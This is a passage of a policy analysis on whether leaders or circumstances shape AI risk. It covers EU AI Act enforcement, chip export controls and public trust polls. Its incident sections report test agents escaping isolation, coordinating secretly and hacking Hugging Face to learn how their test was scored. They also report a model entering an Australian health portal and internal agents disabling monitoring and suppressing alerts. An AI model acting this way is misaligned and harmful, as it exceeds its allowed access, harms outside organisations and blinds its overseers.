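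Merz and the EPP had more influence on the final text of the Omnibus than Trump did. The US government had complained about the code for general-purpose models, and most of the companies with the heaviest duties for such models are American. The Omnibus kept those duties and gave the AI Office more power over the same companies. The machinery exemption, by contrast, helps one of Germany's most important industries.

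### What the Commission has enforced so far

The Commission can now demand documents, test a model and order a company to reduce its risks. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said at a press briefing on 11 September that in extreme cases it could restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He also told the companies that it was "high time" to get their models under control.

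The Commission has used only the mildest of these powers. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to makers of general-purpose models. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such companies, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were harder to answer than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on other organisations during tests. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews. In November it followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI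 Act Newsletter #115*.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has not yet fined a model maker.

A case could fail because the Act exempts research, which lawyers told reporters puts internal testing out of the Commission's reach. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk. The Commission's guidance partly supports this view, since it lists a model's development among the sources of risk that its maker must assess. The argument would be harder to make if the agents ran on a model that the company had not yet put on the EU market. The EU's Court of Justice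 may have to decide, which could take years.

### Is the Act too burdensome or too weak?

Critics in industry say that companies cannot comply with unfinished rules. They were right about the high-risk rules, because the technical standards that explain how to meet them were late, and so were the national authorities that enforce them. By March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission who their contact point was, which was due in August 2025, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Machine builders add that they already follow strict safety laws and would have to prove the same thing twice, as the German industry association VDMA argues in PlasticPortal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*. Small manufacturers have few lawyers to sort out this overlap.

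The complaint is less convincing for frontier models. Meta's Joel Kaplan objected that the code creates legal uncertainty and goes "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". But Meta's main American rivals signed at least the safety chapter, and assessing risks is a modest cost for a company that can afford to train such a model. A better argument is that users in Europe may have to wait for new products. In 2024 Meta withheld its latest models that could read images from the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its dispute at the time, however, was mainly about data protection.

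Other critics think the Act is being weakened. In November 2025 three campaign groups wrote to Virkkunen that the planned changes went well beyond simplification and would deregulate core parts of the Act and of EU privacy law. Members of Parliament told Armangau and Genovese that the main winners would be large American technology companies. A year later The Future Society and other groups, two MEPs and researchers including Stuart Russell argued in an open letter that the strictest duties on frontier models depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those declarations, such as how much computing power a company used.

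That second criticism matters more for safety because the AI Office is small. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. About 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The office can also call on a panel of 60 outside experts, which held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. But experts can only analyse what they hear about, and Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post.

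### Does a law outlast the leaders?

Supporters of legislation often argue that laws survive changes of leader better than orders do. The AI Act is a good test of that claim because several leaders have tried to weaken it.

| What leaders or companies wanted | Result | What it took, or would have taken |
|---|---|---|
| Codes of conduct in place of binding duties on frontier models, 2023 | Mostly failed | A fourth government to help block the law |
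| No AI liability directive, 2025 | Succeeded | A decision by the Commission, with no vote in Parliament or the Council |
| Later high-risk rules, special treatment for machinery, a softer training duty, 2026 | Succeeded | 423 votes to 57 in Parliament, with 174 abstentions, and the Council's approval |
| A pause in the duties on general-purpose models | Failed | The same two majorities |
| A higher computing threshold | Under review | A decision by the Commission, which Parliament or the Council can veto |
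| No investigation or fine for a particular company | Not yet known | A decision by the Commission |

The law slowed the leaders down. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, whereas the Omnibus took more than seven months from proposal to final approval. Leaders also could not be sure of the votes of their own countries' members of Parliament. France had asked for the delay, but only 7 French members voted for the final text, while 9 voted against and 57 abstained, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The French delegations in the Socialist group and in the centrist Renew group, which includes Macron's party, largely abstained, according to Szczepanski (2026), in *AI Omnibus*. The text passed with the support of nearly all EPP members and most Social Democrats, liberals and Greens.

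But the Omnibus also shows that politicians can rewrite a law before its main duties have applied. The duties on frontier models probably survived because they put little burden on European industry. Few European companies make models that powerful, and Mistral had signed the code. If Europe had several companies of OpenAI's size, Macron and Merz might have fought the duties much harder. It's unlikely that the duties survived just because they were harder to repeal, since the same Parliament and Council could have postponed them in the same vote.

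Enforcement depends more on the people in office. The 27 commissioners can decide by majority whether to open a case or impose a fine, and von der Leyen controls their agenda. Her term runs until late 2029. A Commission worried about American tariffs could keep asking for documents and never impose a fine, without amending the Act. The fine on X suggests that this Commission will accept some risk of retaliation. Recalling a leading American model would be much riskier, since European companies and public services may depend on it.

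## Do leaders' choices change the risk, or do circumstances decide?

Friedrich Merz won special treatment for machinery, and Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's reporting rules, but neither outcome proves that the leader made much difference. Another German chancellor would have heard the same complaints from manufacturers, and another American president would have faced the same rivalry with China. Economists and political scientists have tried for two decades to separate what leaders cause from what happens while they are in office. Most of their results are about economic growth, but their methods show what evidence we would need to credit or blame a leader for the risk from AI.

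### What deaths in office reveal

It is hard to measure a leader's effect by comparing a country before and after a change of leader, because the state of the country often causes the change. American voters, for example, are more likely to re-elect a president during a boom than during a recession. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) avoided this problem by looking only at leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents. A heart attack is about as likely in a boom as in a slump, so a lasting change in growth afterwards is probably due to the change of leader.

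Their data cover 130 countries from 1945 to 2000 and include 105 leaders who died in office. They left out 28 who were assassinated, because a failing economy may motivate an assassin, and another 20 for whom they could not reliably estimate the change in growth. For each of the remaining 57, they compared average growth in the five years before the death with the five years after, excluding the year of the death.

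Growth varies under any leader, so Jones and Olken had to check whether it changed more than chance would explain. If σ is the normal year-to-year variation in a country's growth, the difference between two five-year averages has a variance of 2σ²/5 even when leaders don't matter. They divided the square of each observed change by this figure and averaged the results to get a number, J. A J of 1 would mean that nothing unusual happens when a leader dies. They got 1.312, so the changes were about 31% more variable than normal. If the quality of one leader tells you nothing about the next, the size of the effect, θ, is

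θ = σ √((J − 1) / 5)

With σ at about 6 percentage points, θ is about 1.5. So a leader one standard deviation better than average, or better than about five in six, adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth.

Jones and Olken found a larger effect in autocracies, 2.1 points, and could not detect one in democracies. China's economy, for instance, grew by 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and by 5.9% a year after his death. Among autocracies, the effect was strongest in those without political parties and disappeared in those with them. Jones and Olken conclude that leaders matter when other institutions are weak.

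The implications for Xi Jinping are unclear. He leads an autocracy, but it has a large party and ministries that write most of the AI rules. Mao's party, however, did not restrain him much. Jones and Olken also compared only small groups of autocrats, so the differences between those groups are weak evidence.

### How much credit can one leader get?

Later work mostly accepts that leaders matter in general but shows that it is much harder to tell which ones do. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated individual leaders' contributions to economic growth since 1950. Of the 650 who served at least three years and had complete growth data, only about 45 had an effect that the method could distinguish from zero. Most leaders leave office before good and bad luck have averaged out, and the effects of those who stay for decades are hard to separate from the country's long-term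 trend.

Easterly and Pennings found that average growth during a leader's time in office is almost useless as a measure of the leader. Their best estimate credits a leader with only about a sixth of any growth above expectations, so a president whose economy grew three points faster than expected would get credit for about half a point. They also found that autocrats were no more likely to stand out than democratic leaders. Autocrats seem to differ more in quality, but growth in autocracies is so erratic that the differences are hard to see.

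Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, doubted the method of studying deaths more than the conclusion, because 57 deaths is a small sample and an unexpected death may disrupt a country whoever takes over. They instead used all changes of leader and measured how well the leader's identity accounted for growth. Then they shuffled the order in which each country's leaders had served and measured again. If leaders made no difference, the true order should fit no better than a random one, but only 3 of 1,000 random orders fitted better.

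They estimate that leaders account for about 24% of the variation in growth within countries, which again means that an unusually good leader adds roughly 1.5 percentage points of growth. Like Jones and Olken, they found little evidence of an effect in democracies. That could be because elections tend to produce leaders of similar quality, so a very bad leader might still do harm.

Berry and Fowler also assigned American mayors to random periods. The mayors still appeared to explain 61% of the variation in local employment, although they could not have caused any of it. We could just as easily see a false pattern in what happened to AI under Biden and Trump. Berry and Fowler also found that state governors affect public revenue and property crime, but detected no effect on incomes or employment. A leader can therefore change what a government does without much effect on the outcomes people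 care about most.

Nobody can run these tests on AI policy, because capable chatbots have existed for only about four years, and in that time the United States has had two presidents and China one leader. The next best approach is to follow a single policy through a change of president and ask who else wanted each decision. Export controls on AI chips suit this approach because the Commerce Department can change them without asking Congress or inviting public comment. If leaders matter where institutions restrain them least, a president should matter more here than in most American policy.

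### Chip controls under two presidents

Trump has kept the core of Biden's export controls on advanced chips. Biden's administration imposed the controls in October 2022, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and widened them a year later. Since November 2023, American companies have needed a licence to supply such chips to any firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even for delivery to another country. The bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued under Trump on 31 May 2026, confirmed that this rule still applied. Nvidia's best chips also remain off limits to Chinese buyers. Biden and Trump agree on little else about AI, so the rivalry with China is the most likely reason both kept these rules.

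In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce certain new requirements in a rule the Biden administration had issued that January, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. But its treatment of two Nvidia chips, the H20 and the more powerful H200, is better evidence of who influenced the policy.

Nvidia had designed its H20 chip to stay within the Biden administration's export limits. Trump's administration blocked sales of it to China in April 2025, and three months later said it would license them, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. China had supplied 13% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, and the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had spent months lobbying against the block, according to *Market Opens for Nvidia and AMD GPUs*. The H20's military value can hardly have changed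 in three months, so lobbying and the tariff negotiations then under way between Washington and Beijing are a better explanation for the reversal.

In December 2025 Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the US government. One analyst estimated that the H200 was six times as powerful as the H20. Trump said that American customers were already moving to newer chips that China would not get (Kapoor, 2025, *Trump says US will export Nvidia H200 chips to China*). Democratic senators called the decision a "colossal economic and national security failure" that would help China's armed forces and hackers.

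There is evidence for all three explanations of the H200 decision. Rivalry may have favoured selling. Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) cites a source who said Trump saw little extra danger because Huawei already offered systems of comparable performance. Huang had also lobbied for the sales, but Nvidia had just as much interest in selling to China under Biden, who restricted sales anyway. Trump's officials had considered options ranging from exporting no AI chips at all to flooding the Chinese market with them, so circumstances left him plenty of room to choose. This is the clearest case in which a different president would probably have chosen differently.

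The formal rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, followed in January 2026. The bureau replaced its presumption that it would refuse such sales with a review of each application. Exporters must show that American customers will not have to wait longer for chips, and sales of a chip to China may not exceed half of what the company ships to American users. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The bureau kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies that want to use the chips in other countries.

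The decision changed little in practice. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reports that Nvidia had not sold a single H200 to China six weeks after the rule took effect. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described a "paucity of orders", which he attributed to China's efforts to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump allowed the sales, but officials in Beijing who wanted self-reliance had more influence over how many chips were sold.

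On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the controls again. The rules on shipping chips had not stopped Chinese companies from renting American chips in foreign data centres. Data centres abroad that serve customers from China and certain other countries must now identify the end users (Associated Press, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). Sellers also need new licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because Commerce fears that buyers there will pass chips on. The rule took effect immediately, but companies with sales in progress have 90 days to get the licences (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

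Rivalry explains why Washington wanted to close this gap, but not why it took so long. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, had introduced a bill on remote access in 2025, and the House had passed it. The immediate pressure came from a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Huang resigned in November over his ties to a former head of the company, and Bessent said publicly that Commerce had been late to restrict exports to it. Singapore's government had investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations about where servers were going, and Malaysia was checking whether companies had sent imported chips on to other countries, according to the Associated Press.

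Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. If that is right, the president's good relations with Xi affected the timing of the rule more than its content. A president less interested in a trade truce might have acted a year earlier.

Whether chip controls make AI safer is a separate and harder question. Supporters expect them to keep dangerous abilities away from the Chinese armed forces and to preserve American companies' lead, some of which the companies could give up to work on safety. DeepSeek has called the shortage of American-designed chips its biggest difficulty in competing. Critics reply that the controls have encouraged China to build a chip industry that Washington can't influence. Both effects are probably real, but even an exact count of the chips in China wouldn't show which matters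 more for the risk.

### The rules in three systems

Most governments have not yet placed legal duties on the companies that build frontier models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own. Only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and only the EU required developers to evaluate their models. The United States and China, which the paper does not cover, can regulate developers at home, but they have chosen different things to control.

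| | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment testing | Voluntary federal scheme, with up to 30 days' access | Compulsory security assessment for public chatbots, mostly about content | Makers must test the most advanced models themselves |
| Incident reporting | No general federal duty; California requires reports from large developers | Providers must report banned output | Makers must report serious incidents to the AI Office |
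| Publication of safety information | California requires safety plans; the federal testing framework is secret | Safety test results left largely to companies | Makers must publish a summary of training data, but not their safety tests |
| Power to stop a release | No licensing law, but officials have used export controls | Regulators can keep a public chatbot off the market | The Commission can restrict or recall a model but has not yet done so |
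| Reversals since 2023 | Reporting order revoked in 2025; voluntary testing added in 2026; chip controls loosened and tightened | Draft rules on generative AI softened in 2023; general AI law put off | High-risk rules delayed and liability proposal dropped; frontier duties kept |

The United States has had the sharpest reversals in AI policy at the federal level, as one would expect of a system that relies on executive orders. But a model that appears safe under any of these rules when it is released may already have caused harm inside the company that built it.

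### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could hack. It ran them as agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little human direction, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, the agents got out and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

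OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate at the company for six days, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). Two were staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third was a contractor from the safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had been communicating on an unauthorised shared message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

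Hugging Face believed the agents were looking for the answers to the test. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI would score it. Either way, nobody had told them to attack anyone. They were pursuing a good result in ways OpenAI had not foreseen, and this could happen to any company that trains models to succeed at difficult tasks.

Also in July, the UK's AI Security Institute reported 19 cases, across ten test runs, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people, according to Schwab and colleagues. The institute is part of a government with different leaders, and it has no stake in OpenAI's sales. These cases suggest that the technology and the way people test it caused much of the problem.

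Governments learned of the break-in late and reacted very differently. The EU found out from a company's blog post, and the Commission sent OpenAI formal questions in October. The most visible US response was the voluntary September accord. China had no authority over OpenAI, but TC260 warned Chinese developers about a similar attack in its September framework.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on the 30th and sued OpenAI on 16 November. Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI misled the public by promising safety while it tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control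 of agents during tests more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases.

The lawsuit relies on a state ban on unfair business practices and on the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. He is also asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. The total would be trivial if the court counted incidents, but could be large if it counted misled customers. OpenAI replies that California has singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July.

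The British results support OpenAI's claim that the problem is general. But OpenAI had lost control of agents dozens of times, so it had good reason to expect more trouble, and other companies having the same problem is a poor excuse for disclosing only a third of the cases.

The strongest response in the United States came from Bonta, a state attorney general whom the president could not dismiss. He did not need the permission of Trump, who had spent the previous year trying to override state AI laws. This is evidence that institutions matter, although it took a willing attorney general to use them.

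It is much less clear that any government's policy changed the danger. OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice and works in California, which had passed a frontier safety law, but neither measure prevented the attack. If Biden's reporting order had survived, it might have given officials some warning about the models' hacking abilities, but OpenAI could still have run the same test. On 26 August, before California announced its investigation or the Commission asked about the attack, OpenAI said it was isolating its tests better, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. The company may have expected legal trouble, but it also had customers and employees to reassure.

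Those changes did not solve the problem. In October OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring.

### What Australia was not told

On 18 June, a month before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, one of its research models entered a restricted statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the government twelve weeks later, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). The company said the model had reached aggregate data and file names but no patient records, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'* (2026).

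Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to report the breach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). He had a strong case, because whatever his views on AI, he could not protect a government system from an intruder he didn't know about. But emails and text messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that information also moved slowly inside the Australian government.

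Reporting laws would have been of limited help. Reports go to the state under California's law and to Brussels under the AI Act, so neither law guarantees that a company will warn a victim on the other side of the world. Gomez and colleagues, cited by Schwab and colleagues, compared the two laws and found that neither requires companies to report near misses. The laws also provide no way to combine related incidents that are individually too small to report. A laboratory could therefore lose control of its agents many times, each time without serious damage, and never have to report the pattern to a regulator.

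A leader could fix this fairly easily by creating a duty to warn, within a few days, the owner of any system that an agent enters. Officials would not need to judge how dangerous a model is. The duty would also have given Australia most of the winter to check its computers.

### Can anyone rank the three systems?

The evidence does not show that AI is safer under Trump, Xi or von der Leyen, or that it would be safer under somebody else. The cases are too few, and they are not independent. American companies build most of the leading models, use similar methods and hire from the same pool of researchers, so five incidents at three of them may have one cause. The countries also differ in much more than their leaders. If Chinese companies had fewer serious incidents, the reason could be better rules, less capable models or a shortage of chips.

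There is also no agreed measure of AI risk. Economists may argue about growth figures, but they know what they want to measure. The closest equivalent for AI is a count of incidents, which depends on who reports them. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Some of that increase may be due to wider use of AI or more attention from journalists. OpenAI's total tripled when California's investigators asked for it, so a state with a determined regulator will tend to look more dangerous than one that doesn't investigate, even if it is safer.

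Counts of past incidents are also weak evidence about catastrophes. Jones and Olken had a similar difficulty with war. They found no unusual change in conflicts after leaders died, but warned that wars might be too rare for their method to detect an effect. The effect of a policy that halved the chance of an AI catastrophe could go undetected for the same reason.

Finally, companies do a good deal voluntarily. OpenAI invited METR in, and several laboratories published incidents that no regulator knew about. Governments should not get credit for all of this, but companies might behave differently if they faced no prospect of a lawsuit or a new law. Better evidence of governments' effect would be a case in which a regulator imposed a safeguard that companies had refused to adopt, and incidents then fell while the reporting rules stayed the same. None of the three systems has yet produced such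 a case.

### When the technology moves faster than the decision

A study METR published in November 2026 makes delay look riskier. Anthropic gave METR's researchers access to internal data, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that the company's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributes most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research.

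Trump took more than sixteen months to replace the order he had revoked. At the pace METR describes, AI would progress as much in sixteen months as it previously did in 32. The EU has similarly postponed its rules on high-risk uses until December 2027, when models may be very different from the ones legislators had in mind.

This arithmetic warrants caution. The estimate covers a single company and tasks with clear goals, which are easier for AI than much real work. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up, so outsiders cannot properly check the result. Even if models improve twice as fast, the danger may not grow twice as fast, because some of the same progress could go into better monitoring and more secure software.

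Even so, the estimate weakens the case for waiting until the evidence is good. It also means officials cannot rely on what they learned a few months ago. METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, so a minister who read that report in October would have had an outdated picture even of a company that was trying to be open.

Leaders' choices still matter when AI progresses faster, because the timing of a decision becomes more important and leaders often control it. Trump could not have stopped models from getting better at hacking, but he could have set up the testing scheme in 2025. Legislators can speed up later decisions by letting an agency update technical thresholds without a new law, as the AI Act does for computing power, though more then depends on who runs the agency.

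## Whom does the public trust to regulate AI, and does it matter?

In early 2025, people in most countries were more likely to trust the European Union to regulate AI than the United States or China. Trust could matter for safety because voters who trust a leader may accept rules, or a lack of rules, that they would otherwise oppose. But surveys measure trust much better than they measure its effects.

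### The survey of 25 countries

The broadest evidence comes from Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, published in October 2025. Pew surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States between 8 January and 26 April 2025, by telephone in 13 countries, face to face in ten and through a mostly online panel in Australia. It asked 3,605 Americans the same questions in late March. Respondents said how much they trusted their own country, the EU, the United States and China to regulate the use of AI effectively. According to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety*, they could answer "a lot", "some", "not too much" or not at all, and the first two answers count as trust.

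| Regulator | Trust (median) | Do not trust (median) | Where trust was high | Where trust was low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own country | 55% | 32% | India, 89% | Greece, 22% |
| European Union | 53% | 34% | Germany and the Netherlands, about 70% | Mexico, Argentina and Brazil, a third or less |
| United States | 37% | 48% | Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya, 60% or more | Most of Europe |
| China | 27% | 60% | Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia, where more people trusted it than did not | Japan, 7% |

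Each median is the middle value among the 25 countries, so India and Greece count equally. The survey did not include China, so it has no data on whether Chinese people trust their own government to regulate AI.

In 19 countries, adults under 35 were more likely than those aged 50 and over to trust China to regulate AI, according to Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*. In Spain, the gap was 54% to 21%. Younger adults were also more likely to trust the United States in ten countries. People on the right were more likely than people on the left to trust the United States in 15 countries, including Australia, where the gap was 53% to 15%. In some countries, people on the left were more likely to trust the EU. In the Netherlands, 85% of them did, compared with 61% of people on the right.

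Americans were almost evenly split about their own country, with 44% trusting it to regulate AI and 47% not. Among Republicans and people who lean Republican, 54% trusted it, compared with 36% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic. Americans as a whole trusted the EU about as much as they trusted the United States.

### Are people judging the law, the leader or the country?

People who say they trust the EU on AI may be thinking of the AI Act, Ursula von der Leyen, or just their good impression of Europe. Respondents were not asked for their reasons, but the survey's breakdowns suggest that general impressions matter a lot. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. In Poland, the equivalent figures for the EU were 61% and 17%.

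Knowledge of AI law probably matters less. Only 14% of Indians had heard a lot about AI, yet 71% had "a lot" of trust in India to regulate it. People also could not have judged how well the EU supervises frontier models, because its supervisory duties began in August 2025, after the interviews. Some may still have given the EU credit for passing a law.

The effect of people's opinions of their leader is harder to isolate. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) report in *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* that in most of the countries surveyed, supporters of the governing party were more likely to trust their country to regulate AI. This could reflect loyalty to the leader or approval of what the government has done. In the United States, the greater trust among people on the right seems to reflect their opinion of Donald Trump, but a single survey cannot show whether the same people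 would have trusted the federal government less under Joe Biden. Pew also began its interviews before Trump took office.

Repeating a question before and after a change of president is a better test. Pew asked Americans about their confidence in 2024 and again in February 2026, when it surveyed 5,119 adults. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the party that was more confident in 2024 had become the less confident one.

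| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

The most obvious explanation is that each party's supporters trust a government run by their own side, but policy had also changed. A Democrat might have lost confidence because Trump revoked Biden's reporting rules, and a Republican might think that regulating AI well means regulating it less. The parties also diverged on companies, from agreement in 2024 to a 12-point gap by 2026. Trump's friendliness towards the industry may have caused that split, though some companies also moved closer to him.

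Across both parties, the share of Americans with little or no confidence in the government rose from 62% to 67%. The 2025 survey, in which 47% distrusted their country, used a different question. It was about trust in the country rather than confidence in "the government", and people may be more generous to their country than to its government. The gap between the 47% and the 67% therefore doesn't show that trust collapsed.

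### How leaders change what their supporters think

Supporters usually agree with their leader, but that does not prove that he persuaded them, because people also choose leaders they already agree with. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, Barber and Pope (2018) had an unusual chance to separate these explanations because Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on issues such as guns, immigration and the minimum wage. They could therefore truthfully attribute either position to him.

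BYU News' *Does political party trump ideology?* describes the experiment, in which researchers randomly divided 1,300 Americans into three groups and asked for their opinions on a range of policies. Before answering, one group read about Trump's liberal positions, such as his support for a minimum wage above $10. Another read about his conservative positions, and the third got no information about him. Because the groups were random, a large difference between their answers must be due to what they had read.

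Many people moved towards whichever position they thought Trump held. The effect was largest among strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, self-described conservatives and people who knew little about politics. Conservatives moved even when the position was liberal.

Caring about an issue makes people somewhat more resistant to a political leader's influence. In *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, Barber and Pope (2023) asked 978 people to rate how much they cared about 20 issues. Some weeks later, the participants gave their opinions, either with or without being told Trump's position. Among Republicans who did not care about an issue at all, hearing that Trump took the liberal side shifted opinion by the equivalent of 16 in 100 people switching from opposing the policy to supporting it. Among those who cared very much, the shift was equivalent to 11 in 100.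 But when Trump took the conservative side, the Republicans who cared most moved by the equivalent of 9 in 100, while those who did not care hardly moved.

Opposing regulation is a traditional Republican position, so these results suggest that Trump's attacks on AI rules should persuade even Republicans who care about AI. The effect could be weaker outside an experiment, because prominent Republican governors and attorneys general opposed Trump's attempt to override state AI laws, and other research that Barber and Pope cite finds that leaders have less influence when their party sends mixed messages. The experiments also cannot separate Trump's personal influence from that of the Republican Party.

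### How AI became a party issue

AI policy was fairly bipartisan before Trump and Biden fought over it. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied how Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed AI laws between 2019 and 2022. They found broad support for regulation in both parties, even for some of the more controversial kinds. Neither party had an established position on AI, and legislators were willing to listen to academics who seemed nonpartisan.

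Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can turn a new issue into a party fight: how politicians define the problem, what remedy they propose, who campaigns for it, and which existing policy area the issue becomes part of. Sponsors can partly choose the policy area, which the researchers call "subsystem shopping". A sponsor who presents facial recognition as a question of racial justice in policing will run into an old dispute between the parties, but one who presents it as a question of technical accuracy may avoid that dispute. Subsystem shopping became harder as lobbyists organised and legislators moved from easy first steps to stronger rules.

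On this account, AI might have become a partisan issue under almost any president. But the evidence is limited. Only about 2% of invited legislators took the survey, and the case studies cover only laws that passed, which leaves out bills that failed because of party conflict.

Opinions of AI companies have since divided along party lines too. In the 2026 Axios Harris poll of corporate reputations, published in May (Axios, 2026), OpenAI scored 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats. The gap was one point in 2024. In the same poll, 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats. Axios suggests that Trump's enthusiasm may be reassuring his party, but it also offers an explanation unrelated to leaders: young voters, who lean left, fear losing entry-level jobs.

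Anthropic is an exception. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its products, yet Republicans and Democrats rated it within a point of each other, and it ranked 15th of 100 companies while OpenAI ranked 68th. Trump's attack may have had little effect on Republicans, or they might have come to prefer Anthropic, as they did OpenAI, if he had not attacked it. We cannot determine from the poll which explanation is right.

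### Republicans who want more rules than the White House does

Trump has not persuaded most Republicans that AI needs less regulation. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in October 2026, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. Those wanting more included 61% of Republicans, 56% of independents and 74% of Democrats. Navigator is a progressive polling project, but conservatives have found similar results.

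The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative-leaning think tank, polled almost 6,200 people, mostly in five Republican states and Michigan, with a separate national sample. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports that about 80% of respondents nationally wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harm to children, and that 62% of voters thought states should be free to regulate AI use in businesses and homes. The second finding conflicts more directly with White House policy, because the White House was willing to leave state child safety laws alone. The results should be treated with some caution because the institute had campaigned against overriding state laws.

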